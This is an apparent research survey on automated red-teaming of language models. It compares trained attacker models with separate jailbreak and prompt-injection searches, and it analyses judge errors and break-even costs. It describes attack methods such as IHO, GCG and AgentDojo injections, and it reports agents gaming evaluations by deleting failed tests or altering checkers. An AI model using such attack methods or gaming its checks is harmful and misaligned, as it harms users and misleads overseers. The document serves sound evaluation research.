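For the jailbreak tests, a language model saw samples of the test set and wrote the 5,000 behaviors used for DPO in the same style. The success rates therefore show that one attacker can cover many closely related goals, but they are much weaker evidence that it can cover unfamiliar ones. The success rates also depend on ranking the method's 25 candidates by the probability that the target gives the desired text, which many commercial services don't reveal.

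Some of the results also depend more on a judge than others. For the harmful sentences, a program only has to compare the target's output with the desired text. For the other three sets in the table, a language model judges whether the attack succeeded. One printed example of a successful "hallucination" continues a piece of vampire fiction, which is not really a factual error. Li and colleagues report that the attacker sometimes exploited their judges.

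### What an attacker learns from a faulty judge

Suppose a target fails on 1% of attempts. The judge catches all of these failures but also wrongly flags 3% of the other responses. It then flags about 4% of responses, and only a quarter of the flags are correct. The update makes all flagged attacks more likely, so at this stage the attacker mostly learns to trigger false flags. If false flags are easier to reproduce than real failures, their share of the flags will grow as training continues.

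For example, in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained attackers to make GPT-3 produce false statements. One judge was a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims, and it classified about three-quarters of held-out claims correctly. It labeled 61% of a sample of GPT-3's statements false before the attacker was trained, and 95% false when GPT-3 was given the attacker's prompts. But the new statements showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or violent passages that made no factual claim, and the judge had no category for such text.

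The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new judge on the labels. An attacker trained with this judge raised the share labeled false from 30% to 74%, mostly by steering GPT-3 toward the kind of political claims common in misinformation. The new judge recognized only 44% of false ordinary statements, but it had the advantage of being trained on text from GPT-3 itself, including text that was neither true nor false. When the researchers replaced the human labels with ChatGPT's, the attacker went back to exploiting the judge.

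Stronger judges make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge and picked out 274 successes whose written justifications suggested that the target had done something undesirable, but not what the attack was meant to achieve. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that every attack had missed its goal. Because these cases were selected for looking suspicious, the number does not show how common the error is. A different judge rejected 223 of them (81%), which suggests that a second judge can remove many such errors, but not all. An attacker can also cheat to produce an apparent success, for example by leaving out a piece of personal data that the task requires the attack to contain, so Liu and colleagues check the attack as well as the response.

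### How often judges err on attacks

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on a larger scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Their five attack methods ranged from repeating the request to optimizing an attack with a judge's feedback. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The raters scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. When they checked 90 ratings, the researchers agreed with 95% of the raters' decisions on whether a response was harmful.

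The raters judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The raters were lenient toward the attacks, since they counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response did not help much. Combining several judges did not help much either, because they often made the same mistakes. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised accuracy to 70%.

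The title somewhat overstates the result. The sample included only responses that had misled StrongREJECT or were actually harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that make up most responses and are easy to recognize. The judges would do much better if tested on all responses. But the flagged responses are the ones that matter for training, because they earn a reward.

Judge errors also changed the ranking of attack methods. On the smallest target, a method that tries up to 10,000 variants of each request had the highest uncorrected ASR. It came last when the researchers multiplied each method's ASR by its judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. During optimization, later responses were not consistently more harmful than early ones, according to the human raters.

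### Correcting a success rate

A single flag is weak evidence that an attack succeeded, but several flags for the same scenario are stronger. Let p now stand for the judge's precision, and suppose a scenario has K flagged successes. If the flags are right or wrong independently of one another, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one is real:

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each flag independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, a scenario with one flag has a 30% chance of being really broken, one with two flags has a 51% chance, and one with ten has a 97% chance. Suppose an attacker earns at least one flag in 60 of 100 scenarios, so the reported attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. The expected number of scenarios really broken is 18 if each of the 60 has exactly one flag, and about 58 if each has ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several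 flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Assuming that flags are independent is risky with a trained attacker, which may write nearly the same attack ten times and mislead the judge in the same way each time. In the extreme case, the flags are all right in 30% of scenarios and all wrong in the other 70%. Precision is still 0.3, but ten flags in a scenario then give no more evidence of a failure than one. A tester should therefore count only flags from clearly different attacks, or have people check a sample of scenarios directly.

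The formula also ignores real successes that the judge missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction that covers both kinds of error. For a success rate per attempt, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags and specificity is the share of failures that it leaves unflagged. If the judge flags 20% of attempts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the true rate is about 14%. If specificity is only 80%, the same 20% of flags implies no real successes at all.

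Training the attacker can lower the judge's specificity, so values measured on ordinary responses or on an earlier version of the attacker may be far too favorable. The tester has to measure them again on the trained attacker's output. It also helps to test with a separate judge that the attacker had no chance to adapt to during training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) does this and adds human ratings, which largely agreed with the automatic scores.

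### Rewards that a program can check

When a failure leaves a record, as the invented lunch does in the calendar, a program can check for it without interpreting what the assistant wrote. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, argues more generally that an agent judged by a language model may learn to hold a convincing conversation without making the required change, whereas a check of the final state rewards only the change.

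Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker with such a check in *David vs. Goliath*. The target was an assistant based on the open model Qwen2.5 32B, working in AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks. The attacker had no tools and could only send the assistant messages, which made the attack a kind of jailbreak. The attack succeeded if the assistant carried out a specified forbidden action with the correct details or revealed a specified secret.

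Success was rare at first, so the reward also included partial credit for how coherent the attack was, as rated by a language model. Half of the training attempts used an easier version of the target, whose instructions did not tell it to watch for security problems. The researchers chose training tasks that the target usually refused. They left out tasks it was unable to perform, because an attacker training on those would mainly learn to give clearer instructions.

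After training on 70 tasks, the attacker succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts on 41 held-out tasks. The same model, instructed to act as an attacker but not trained as one, succeeded in 1.7%. With ten attempts per task, the estimated attack success rate was 80.4% for the trained attacker and 15.0% for the untrained one. Training took 156 GPU-hours.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected test tasks on which the untrained attacker almost always failed. They also created the tasks by varying the details and wording of a smaller set of scenarios, so some held-out tasks probably resemble training tasks. But the judge's scores affected only training, not whether an attack counted as a success, and without the judge's partial credit the attacker still succeeded in 58.5% of attempts. Partial credit gives the attacker frequent feedback, although a failed attack that the judge scores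 highly can still earn a substantial reward during training.

Programmed checks also have weaknesses. Some use a language model to judge the parts that are hard to specify, and agents can exploit that model. During reinforcement learning with *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for agents, an agent learned to earn undeserved passes by writing complicated code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model in the checker. Adding a check on style fixed the problem. Purely mechanical checks can fail too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes agents that got full marks on programming tasks by deleting the tests they had failed or altering the checker. An attacker that controls only one planted sentence has less opportunity to do this, but it can still exploit a check that is too broad, such as one that counts any new calendar entry as a success.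 The same paper reports that weaker models can repair checkers well enough to reduce cheating by stronger agents. Each repaired checker must still accept solutions already known to be legitimate.

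## One trained attacker compared with separate searches

Training one attacker is worthwhile only if three conditions hold. First, the scenarios must have enough in common that attacks on some of them teach the attacker how to attack the rest. Second, there must be enough scenarios to justify a training run; five would be too few, however well the training went. Third, the amortization gap must be small, meaning that the shared attacker is almost as strong in each scenario as a dedicated search would be. If the attacker breaks only the easy scenarios, a tester gains little from training it, even with 5,000 scenarios to test.

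### The break-even number of scenarios

Let T be the cost of training the attacker, c_search the cost of a separate search for one scenario, and c_attacker the cost of using the trained attacker on one scenario. For n scenarios, separate searches cost n · c_search and the trained attacker costs T + n · c_attacker. The two totals are equal when

n = T / (c_search − c_attacker).

Suppose training the attacker takes 50,000 queries to the target, each use of it takes 20, and each separate search takes 300. The trained attacker then saves 280 queries per scenario, so it needs fewer queries in total once there are more than about 179 scenarios. Including training, it takes 60,000 queries for 500 scenarios, compared with 150,000 for separate searches, but 52,000 for 100 scenarios, compared with 30,000.

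New releases of the target can change this calculation. If each release brings 100 scenarios and the tester retrains the attacker every time, the attacker saves 28,000 queries per release before counting retraining. Retraining therefore reduces total queries only if it takes fewer than 28,000. If it takes 50,000, the tester uses 22,000 more queries on every release than separate searches would.

Researchers in physics face the same choice when they train neural networks to replace conventional equation solvers. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review of that work, examines how the break-even point depends on the speed-up. With S = c_search / c_attacker, the formula becomes

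n = (T / c_search) · 1 / (1 − 1/S).

The last factor is 1.11 at S = 10 and 1.01 at S = 100, so beyond a tenfold speed-up, making the attacker faster barely lowers the break-even point, and the training cost matters much more. In the example, where S is 15, making the attacker free to use would lower the break-even point only from 179 scenarios to 167, whereas halving the training cost would lower it to about 89. A trained attacker that runs hundreds of times faster than a search may therefore still not be worth training.

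Break-even points vary widely between fields. In *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training the model takes about 50,000 evaluations of candidate molecules, compared with about 500 per new problem for a genetic algorithm, so the break-even point is about 100 problems. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025), on the design of mechanical structures, gives a break-even point of 2.32 million uses. Generating the training data took 168 GPU-days and the final training run another 16, while each use saves the equivalent of only six or seven seconds of GPU time. The paper argues that this computation is justified because a fast model also helps designers who lack large computers. A red-teamer might make a similar argument if the attacker can be trained in advance and results are due within hours of receiving a new model.

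### What belongs in the calculation

The formula assumes that both methods achieve the same result. If the trained attacker breaks fewer scenarios, the tester can follow it with a separate search wherever it fails. Let a be the share of scenarios that the trained attacker breaks. The cost per scenario is then c_attacker + (1 − a) · c_search, and the break-even number becomes

n = T / (a · c_search − c_attacker).

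With a = 60% and the other figures unchanged, training breaks even after about 313 scenarios instead of 179. If a is below 20/300, or about 7%, it never breaks even. A large amortization gap raises the number of scenarios needed to break even, even for a tester who is willing to fill the gap with searches.

Queries to the target may be only a small part of the expense. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that develops attack strategies without training a model. Its two runs cost $116, and judging accounted for 54% and 72% of the spending because three judges scored every response. In *Agent Against Agent*, the largest preparation cost was the language model that explored strategies, at about $115 without a subscription. Searches also depend on luck, so testers may repeat them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) ran four independent searches per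 task with different random seeds, which multiplies c_search by four.

*S1-Evo* (2026) includes preparation in its reported token use. The method first builds a library of experience for each of four benchmarks, then uses it to write an attack for each new task without feedback from the target. Building the four libraries took 339,000 attacker tokens, and each attack took another 687 on average. With preparation spread over the test tasks, the average was 1,091 tokens per task, only 9% less than the 1,195 used by an iterative search. At these averages, a library must be used for about 170 tasks before it saves tokens overall. These counts exclude tokens used by the target and the judge. The stronger argument for the library is its success rate of 72%, compared with 28% for the search.

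The same arithmetic applies when the tester spreads the cost over targets instead of scenarios. After the initial $116, testing each further target with *AutoRISE*'s attacks cost between $1 and $3. This saves money only if the attacks still work on the new target and the tester doesn't have to repeat the discovery phase.

### The first trained replacements for jailbreak searches

Two attacker models from April 2024 show how the source of the training data affects the amount of compute needed. Both were designed to replace searches such as GCG. GCG uses the target's internal gradients to find a string that makes the target likely to comply with a harmful request when the string is added to it.

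*AmpleGCG* (2024) trained its attacker on the results of such searches. The follow-up paper, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), explains that a GCG search returns one string but passes through many others that also work. *AmpleGCG* kept all the candidates, filtered them with a model that scores harmfulness, and trained the attacker on 200 successful strings for each request. The attacker could then produce many strings for a new request without a search.

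The total compute for an attacker built this way includes the searches it learned from. According to the review of equation solvers, a network trained on 1,000 solved problems cannot save compute overall until it has been used about 1,000 times, however fast it is, if each training solution took as much compute as a conventional solve. Likewise, an attacker trained on 300 full searches has to replace about 300 more before it saves any compute. The exception is when the tester needed to search those 300 scenarios anyway, because the training data then requires no extra searches.

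AdvPrompter avoided this by having the attacker propose candidates during training. Paulus and colleagues report that it writes attacks about 800 times faster than the optimization-based methods. But training it takes as long as 48 searches, so it saves time overall only after about 48 requests. That number would barely change if it wrote attacks ten times more slowly. The estimate also doesn't account for its lower success rate per attempt.

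### A shared attacker in a driving simulation

Tests of self-driving cars directly compare shared and separate attackers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and looked for the most likely way to cause a collision. The researchers ran a separate search for each starting position. Collisions were possible because the driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road.

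Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, then trained one attacker for a range of starting conditions. The attacker receives five numbers describing each start: the pedestrian's position along and across the road, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. At each of up to 50 time steps, it sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. It receives a penalty for every unlikely setting and a very large one if no collision occurs, so a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

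For the separate searches, the researchers divided the range of each number in half, which gave 32 regions, and ran three methods from the center of each region. One method was a tree search. The other two trained a new neural network for each starting point. One used a simple network that takes the simulator's internal state as input, and the other used a recurrent network that instead keeps a memory of its earlier actions. The shared attacker was also a recurrent network.

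| Attacker | Collisions at the 32 points | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tree searches | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Separate simple networks | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Separate recurrent networks | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| Shared recurrent network | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |

The shared attacker found collisions from fewer starting points than the separate networks did, but the collisions it found were more likely. The averages appear to cover only the collisions found, so they leave out the seven starting points where it found none, which may be the hardest ones. This may explain part of its lead in the average score, but it does not affect its best score.

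The shared attacker also converged faster, settling on a solution after about 100 training iterations, while the separate recurrent networks were still improving after 500. Those 500 iterations were split among 32 networks, about 16 each, so the separate networks may have needed more time. Wherever the shared attacker found a likelier collision, the separate search had stopped short of the optimum. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of sharing when training is limited, but not how the methods would compare if every search ran until it stopped improving.

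Koren and Kochenderfer also let the shared attacker try starting conditions from anywhere in each region and kept its best result. It then found a collision in all 32 regions, with a best score of −91.67. This can't be compared directly with the separate networks' 30 collisions, because those networks could start only from the center points. But it does show a weakness of searching on a grid, since the most likely collision didn't start from any of the 32 points. A finer grid quickly increases the number of searches. Three sections per number would require 243, and four would require 1,024.

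The assumption that scenarios have something in common is more likely to hold here than in most settings. A pedestrian who starts ten centimeters farther back can cause nearly the same collision with nearly the same movements, but two requests to a language model that differ by one word may need quite different attacks. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same framework to language models by training an attacker to continue harmless conversations with likely-sounding text that draws unsafe replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods. Those methods were AdvPrompter, other language models used as attackers, and a fixed set of human-written prompts, so the result does not show how a shared attacker compares with separate searches.

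### One attacker for a hundred harmful behaviors

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes a broader comparison for jailbreaks. It introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains an attacker using only the target's responses. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. In each training cycle, the attacker writes attacks for a set of harmful behaviors, the target responds, and a judge scores each response between 0 and 1. The program pairs high-scoring attacks with low-scoring ones for the same behavior and updates the attacker with DPO. The next cycle starts from the improved attacker, which may elicit behaviors that earlier versions could not.

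The researchers took 100 behaviors in ten categories from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They trained one attacker per target on 60 behaviors, six from each category, and held out the other 40. Each method had 512 attempts per behavior, and an attempt counted as a success if the judge, StrongREJECT, scored the response above 0.8.

The separate searches were GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. GCG needs access to the target's internals, PAIR uses a language model to write the attacks, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the request. Jailbreak-R1 is another trained attacker, which the researchers used as published. The untrained attacker is the diffusion model before IHO training, with slightly different settings. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 40 held-out behaviors, and its last column gives IHO's ASR on the training behaviors.

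| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained | IHO | IHO, training behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 65% | 57% | 78% | 53% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 85% | 60% | 88% | 68% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 72% | 68% | 50% | 80% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 12% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 12% | 0% | 38% | 23% | 45% | 55% |
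| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 17% | 0% | 45% | 23% | 53% | 57% |

The first three targets have only standard safety training. The developers of the other three trained them specifically to withstand attacks. The model with circuit breakers, for instance, tends to answer harmful requests with incoherent text.

On the held-out behaviors, IHO had the highest rate against every target. Its lead over the best separate search was 8 to 12 percentage points on the standard targets, or only three to five of the 40 behaviors, and 33 to 60 points on the specially defended targets. IHO did better on the held-out behaviors than on the training behaviors for four of the six targets. The researchers attribute this partly to the held-out behaviors being slightly easier, since most other methods also did better on them.

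The test also included AmpleGCG, which scored no higher than 25% on any target. GCG, the search whose results AmpleGCG was trained on, scored 60% to 82% on the standard targets. GCG optimized its strings directly against each target, while AmpleGCG's strings had to transfer from other models.

The large lead on the defended targets partly reflects weak searches. PAIR normally revises its attacks in response to the target's answers, but to give it 512 attempts, the researchers used 512 parallel runs of one step each, so it could not revise them. It did no better in its usual form, with 30 parallel runs of three steps each, but this allows only 90 attempts and two rounds of revision. Best-of-N never uses feedback. GCG optimizes only for an affirmative answer, which a defended target may give without providing anything harmful. No search in the table optimizes each attack over many rounds for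 what the judge rewards.

### The cost of training IHO

The 512 attempts in the table come after training and do not include IHO's training queries. The study's settings list 15,360 training samples and six cycles. The published procedure draws new samples in every cycle, so the total is probably 92,160, or 1,536 per training behavior, which is three times the number of attempts in the test. If 15,360 is the total for all six cycles, there are 256 samples per behavior.

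The comparison on held-out behaviors is fair for a tester who already has the attacker, but not for one who would first have to train it, because the 512 attempts don't include the work of training. The same is true of Jailbreak-R1. GCG also used more than 512 responses for each behavior. It ran 500 optimization steps with 50 responses at each step, and the researchers scored the last 512.

The study provides enough data for a rough break-even estimate. To reach a 30% success rate, IHO needed 11 attempts per behavior, the untrained diffusion attacker 252 and PAIR 416. If training took 92,160 samples, IHO breaks even with PAIR after about 230 behaviors and with the untrained attacker after about 380. If it took 15,360, those break-even points fall to about 38 and 64 behaviors. They would differ at a higher success rate, and on the defended targets there might be no break-even point, because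 the separate searches never reach the required success rate.

The study does not compare the shared attacker with IHO trained afresh for each behavior, which would be the most informative comparison. The method allows such training, and the researchers trained on single behaviors when choosing their settings. For the main results, they trained one attacker on all 60 behaviors to reduce cost. The results therefore show that a shared attacker can outperform several other methods, but they do not measure the amortization gap.

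Training an attacker on a single behavior used 512 samples. Training the shared attacker on 60 behaviors used the same number of samples as 30 of these runs, half of what 60 separate runs would have needed. The shared attacker could then be used on the 40 held-out behaviors without further training.

### How many of IHO's successes were real

IHO trains on scores from the same judge that later decides whether an attack succeeded, so some of its gain may come from exploiting the judge's errors. The researchers checked this with a different automatic judge, the HarmBench classifier. On the held-out behaviors, training still raised the ASR from 33% to 53% for the target with latent adversarial training and from 28% to 53% for the one with continuous adversarial training. For the target with circuit breakers, the gain was only 10 percentage points (from 50% to 60%), compared with 47 under the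 original judge. On Llama 3 8B, the ASR was 88% both before and after training.

One researcher also labeled up to 100 flagged responses by hand for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which combination had produced them. The researchers then corrected the success rates with the formula for several flags of limited precision. All the rates fell, most for the target with circuit breakers, but IHO remained clearly ahead of the untrained attacker. The untrained attacker's success rate against the circuit-breaker target dropped from 36.7% to 11.7%, based on labels for all 65 of its flagged responses.

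This is good evidence that IHO learned to do more than mislead the judge. The exact rates are less certain because only one person did the labeling and the flags may not be independent.

The ranking also depends on the score required for success. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, IHO succeeded on every held-out behavior for all six targets, but Best-of-N did the same on the three standard targets. IHO's advantage on those three is in how harmful the responses are, since both methods got at least a moderately harmful response to every behavior.

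In a smaller experiment, the researchers applied IHO training to PAIR's attacker, which writes from left to right. Its ASR rose on every target tested except the one with circuit breakers. There the ASR fell, even though the average harm score on held-out behaviors rose from 0.014 to 0.046. The researchers suspect the attacker learned to make milder requests, which draw slightly harmful responses more often but rarely draw one that scores 0.8 or higher. Training to raise the average score can therefore weaken the rare strong attacks that a tester with many attempts is looking for.

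### Using an IHO attacker on other targets

The researchers also tried each attacker on targets it had not trained against. An attacker usually did best on its own target and nearly as well on targets of similar robustness. Attackers trained on robust targets worked on other robust ones, which suggests that different defenses share weaknesses, but they were less effective against weakly defended targets. Attackers trained on weakly defended targets were ineffective against robust ones. IHO also outperformed the other methods on targets with an additional content filter, including a commercial model, sometimes with an attacker trained on a different target.

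A tester with several similar targets can spread the training cost further this way. If one attacker serves four targets with 100 scenarios each, the n in the break-even formula is 400. The researchers accept that a transferred attacker cannot replace a separate training run for a target with a very different defense. *Agent Against Agent* argues more generally that attackers trained with reinforcement learning often transfer poorly. It argues that this makes them particularly costly to use on frontier agents, because each training query costs more and the tester may have to train again for each target.

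### The case for separate searches

A separate search needs no training set, so it suits a tester with one unusual scenario. It also adapts to the defense being tested, even if that defense did not exist when an attacker was last trained. And it can use more computation on a scenario where attacks keep failing. This matters most when the tester wants to know whether a particular failure is possible at all, because a shared attacker can do well on average and still fail in that scenario.

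A separate search can include learning, although *PISmith* repeats the usual objection that a search learns nothing the tester can reuse. *Learning to Inject* uses reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single pair of one user task and one malicious goal, until the model succeeds or has used 260 queries. Against GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo's banking environment, this succeeded on 36.6% of pairs, compared with 19.4% for the same procedure without updates to the model and 13.9% for an evolutionary search with the same number of queries. On two open 4-billion-parameter targets, the evolutionary search did about as well as the trained model, so learning seems to help mainly when the target is hard to break.

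*Learning to Inject* also compares the products of such searches with a shared attacker, RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries. The searches produced fixed strings from five banking tasks, with at most 260 queries each. Both methods trained against GPT-5-nano, and the researchers then tested them on eight new pairs from all four AgentDojo environments. The strings did better on four of five targets, for example 48% against 25% on GPT-4o-mini. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano, 25% against 10%, and succeeded only on the two pairs from the banking environment it had trained in. Eight pairs are too few to rank the methods in general. The researchers also chose the five source tasks because the searches had gone well there, so a full query count would include the searches they passed over. Still, the result shows that a shared attacker can be weaker than a few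 reused search results when its training scenarios are too narrow.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for learning anew in each scenario. Its attacker makes 120 attempts per behavior, in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, a small update makes the highest-scoring attacks more likely. The program discards these updates before the attacker starts on the next behavior. The paper compares this method with 120 attempts without updates, on 200 HarmBench behaviors and four targets: Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

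They started either from an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters or from Jailbreak-R1, which has the same architecture but had already been trained on jailbreaks. The four combinations had the following ASRs, averaged over the targets.

| Starting model | No updates | Updates for each behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 38% | 57% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 61% | 79% |

Separate learning for each behavior (57%) came close to one attacker trained in advance (61%), and it needed no training set. It was slightly ahead on Llama 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b but well behind on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 44% against 58.5%. Combining the two methods beat either one alone on every target, so they seem to contribute different things. Training in advance gives the attacker better first attempts, and separate learning then concentrates on what works for each behavior.

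The updates need no extra queries, but they require computation, and the count of 120 attempts excludes Jailbreak-R1's original training. The reward also used the same HarmBench classifier that helped decide whether attacks succeeded, although the ranking stayed the same under an independent judge. The gain also depends on careful tuning. For the ordinary model attacking Llama 3 8B, updates raised the ASR from 49% to 66%, but changing a single part of the method, such as the number of rounds or how it weights high scores, usually brought the rate back to around 50%.

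Feedback helped much less in PAIR and another search, TAP, which show the attacker its earlier attempts and their results without updating it. In these tests, both did far worse than independent attempts, with average success rates between 5% and 25% depending on the target. Wallace and colleagues had found that revising attacks in sequence beats independent attempts, but they used a far more capable attacker. A model with 7 billion parameters may be too weak to learn much from a record of its failures.

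In prompt-injection scenarios unlike those it had trained on, GPT-Red had a higher ASR than the untrained GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries to the target. Both models revised their attacks as they went, so the difference shows what training adds to an already strong search. The comparison excludes the compute used to train GPT-Red, which only a developer with a great many scenarios could justify. For everyone else, Hu and colleagues suggest carrying over what the attacker learns on one behavior to the next, which would use less compute but has not yet been tested.

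## Goals and contexts the attacker was not trained on

A trained attacker saves computation only if it works on scenarios outside its training set. The usual evidence that it does is its success rate on held-out scenarios, but these can range from near-copies of training scenarios to scenarios that have very little in common with any of them.

### Four ways a scenario can be new

Suppose an attacker has learned to put false lunches in an office assistant's calendar by adding text to a supplier's report. A false dentist's appointment would be a new instance of a goal it already knows. Making the assistant forward a confidential contract would be a new kind of goal, because the assistant must take a different action. The context would be new if the attacker had to place its text on a travel-booking site, where the assistant has different tools. The tester may also change how success is measured,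 for example by replacing a language model judge with a program that inspects the calendar.

Scoring the same attacks and responses with a new measure changes only the verdicts. An attacker that has learned to exploit one judge will usually do worse under another. Its success rate can also fall because the new measure checks for something slightly different from the goal the attacker was given.

Many held-out tests cover only new instances of categories the attacker was trained on. IHO, for example, did about as well on its held-out behaviors as on its training behaviors, but both sets came from the same ten categories, so the result is not evidence of how it would do on a new category.

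### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tests new kinds of goal and a new measure at the same time. The goals come from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. Garak has a detector for each type of failure, usually a program that searches the response for certain patterns.

The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals. Twelve involve offensive, threatening or sexual language. The other three are to make the target disregard its instructions, produce Windows product keys, or output codes for testing antivirus software. The held-out goals mostly concern code. They include writing malware, exploiting a flaw in web templates, emitting control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and importing software packages that do not exist. The researchers chose held-out goals that are rare in the data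 used to train content filters.

The attacker receives each goal in ordinary language. The researchers asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, for 100 specific examples of each goal, 20 general ways to disguise a request, and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for judging the response. Each pairing of an example with a disguise makes one prompt for the attacker, so a single goal can yield 2,000 prompts. The training goals supplied 36,220 prompts for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The held-out goals supplied another 29,400. This process doesn't require a detector, so a tester can repeat it for a goal nobody has tested before.

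The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary safety training. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using a judge's answers to the rubric as the reward. They trained separate attackers against three targets (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B) and tested them on the first two. The judge was either Qwen3-8B or the target itself, and the target generally worked better.

They then picked the attacker with the highest success rate on the validation prompts, which had trained against Gemma with Gemma as the judge. On the trained goals, 85% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 33.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On the unseen goals, 29.4% succeeded, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model. Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. These figures are the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded, not the percentage of scenarios with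 at least one success.

Training added 51 percentage points on the trained goals but only 8 to 17 on the unseen ones. The untrained model received the same examples and disguises, so these gains come from training, not from the larger model's help.

### What the drop from 85% to 29% measures

The 85% figure comes from an easy test. The researchers put about 97% of the prompts for the trained goals in the training set and divided the rest between the validation and test sets. If the split was random, nearly every example and disguise in the test set also appeared in training, and only the combinations were new.

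The measure also changed. Qwen3-235B scored responses for the trained goals, using the same rubrics that had supplied the training reward, while garak's detectors scored responses for the unseen goals. The drop therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar goals and a different measure. Garak also has detectors for the trained goals, so scoring both sets with garak would help separate the two effects.

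For some unseen goals, the mismatch was so large that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded. One such goal was to make the target leak personal data through the address of an image. The generated prompts did not make clear that the response had to contain an image, but the detector counted only responses that did. If a quarter of the goals were impossible for this reason, an average success rate of 29.4% across all goals would mean about 39% on the others.

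The detectors make other errors. The malware detector checks only whether the response contains code. It missed some Python code and had no patterns for PowerShell, so it marked some successful attacks as failures. In other cases, the target refused the request but wrote related code, and the detector counted this as a success. The researchers note that judging whether such partial code is dangerous takes a security expert, and they did not have people check the results.

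### Overfitting to the trained goals

The researchers also tested the best attacker after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training prompts. Success on the trained goals was highest after three epochs, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. They suggest that the attacker may be overfitting to its training goals beyond one epoch.

This would make sense if early training teaches skills that help with any goal, such as writing detailed instructions and using the suggested disguise well. Later improvements may depend more on what works for eliciting insults and slurs, which helps little with eliciting faulty code.

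The validation set could not reveal the problem because it contained only trained goals. Choosing by validation score selected the attacker with 29.4% success on unseen goals over the one with 37.8%. A tester with a new goal and no detector for it would have made the same choice, so 29.4% is the fairer estimate of the method's success rate on new goals. Reserving a few entire goals for validation would give a better basis for choosing an attacker and deciding when to stop training.

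Rewarding variety may help too. In one experiment, the researchers gave the attacker an extra reward for attacks that differed from those of the untrained model. Success fell slightly on the trained goals and rose on the unseen ones. But when they added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly even on the trained goals.

### Why a single goal led to more reward hacking

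Before training on many goals, the researchers trained attackers on one goal at a time, using garak's detector directly as the reward. Success rates usually rose, but some attackers found shortcuts. When the instructions contained an example of an attack, the attacker sometimes copied it. The malware attacker learned to make vague requests for security-related scripts. The target often answered with harmless code, which the detector counted as malware.

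The researchers found no significant reward hacking of this kind in the attacker trained on 15 goals, and its attacks were more detailed. Training on many goals makes a shortcut less rewarding. A vague request for a script gets no reward when the judge's questions are about insults. If the prompts are spread evenly over 15 goals, a trick that works for only one of them can raise the average reward by at most about 7 percentage points.

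But the attackers differed in more than the number of goals. The later one also had more detailed prompts, and its reward came from a five-question rubric instead of a pattern search. A single-goal attacker trained with a good rubric might have behaved just as well.

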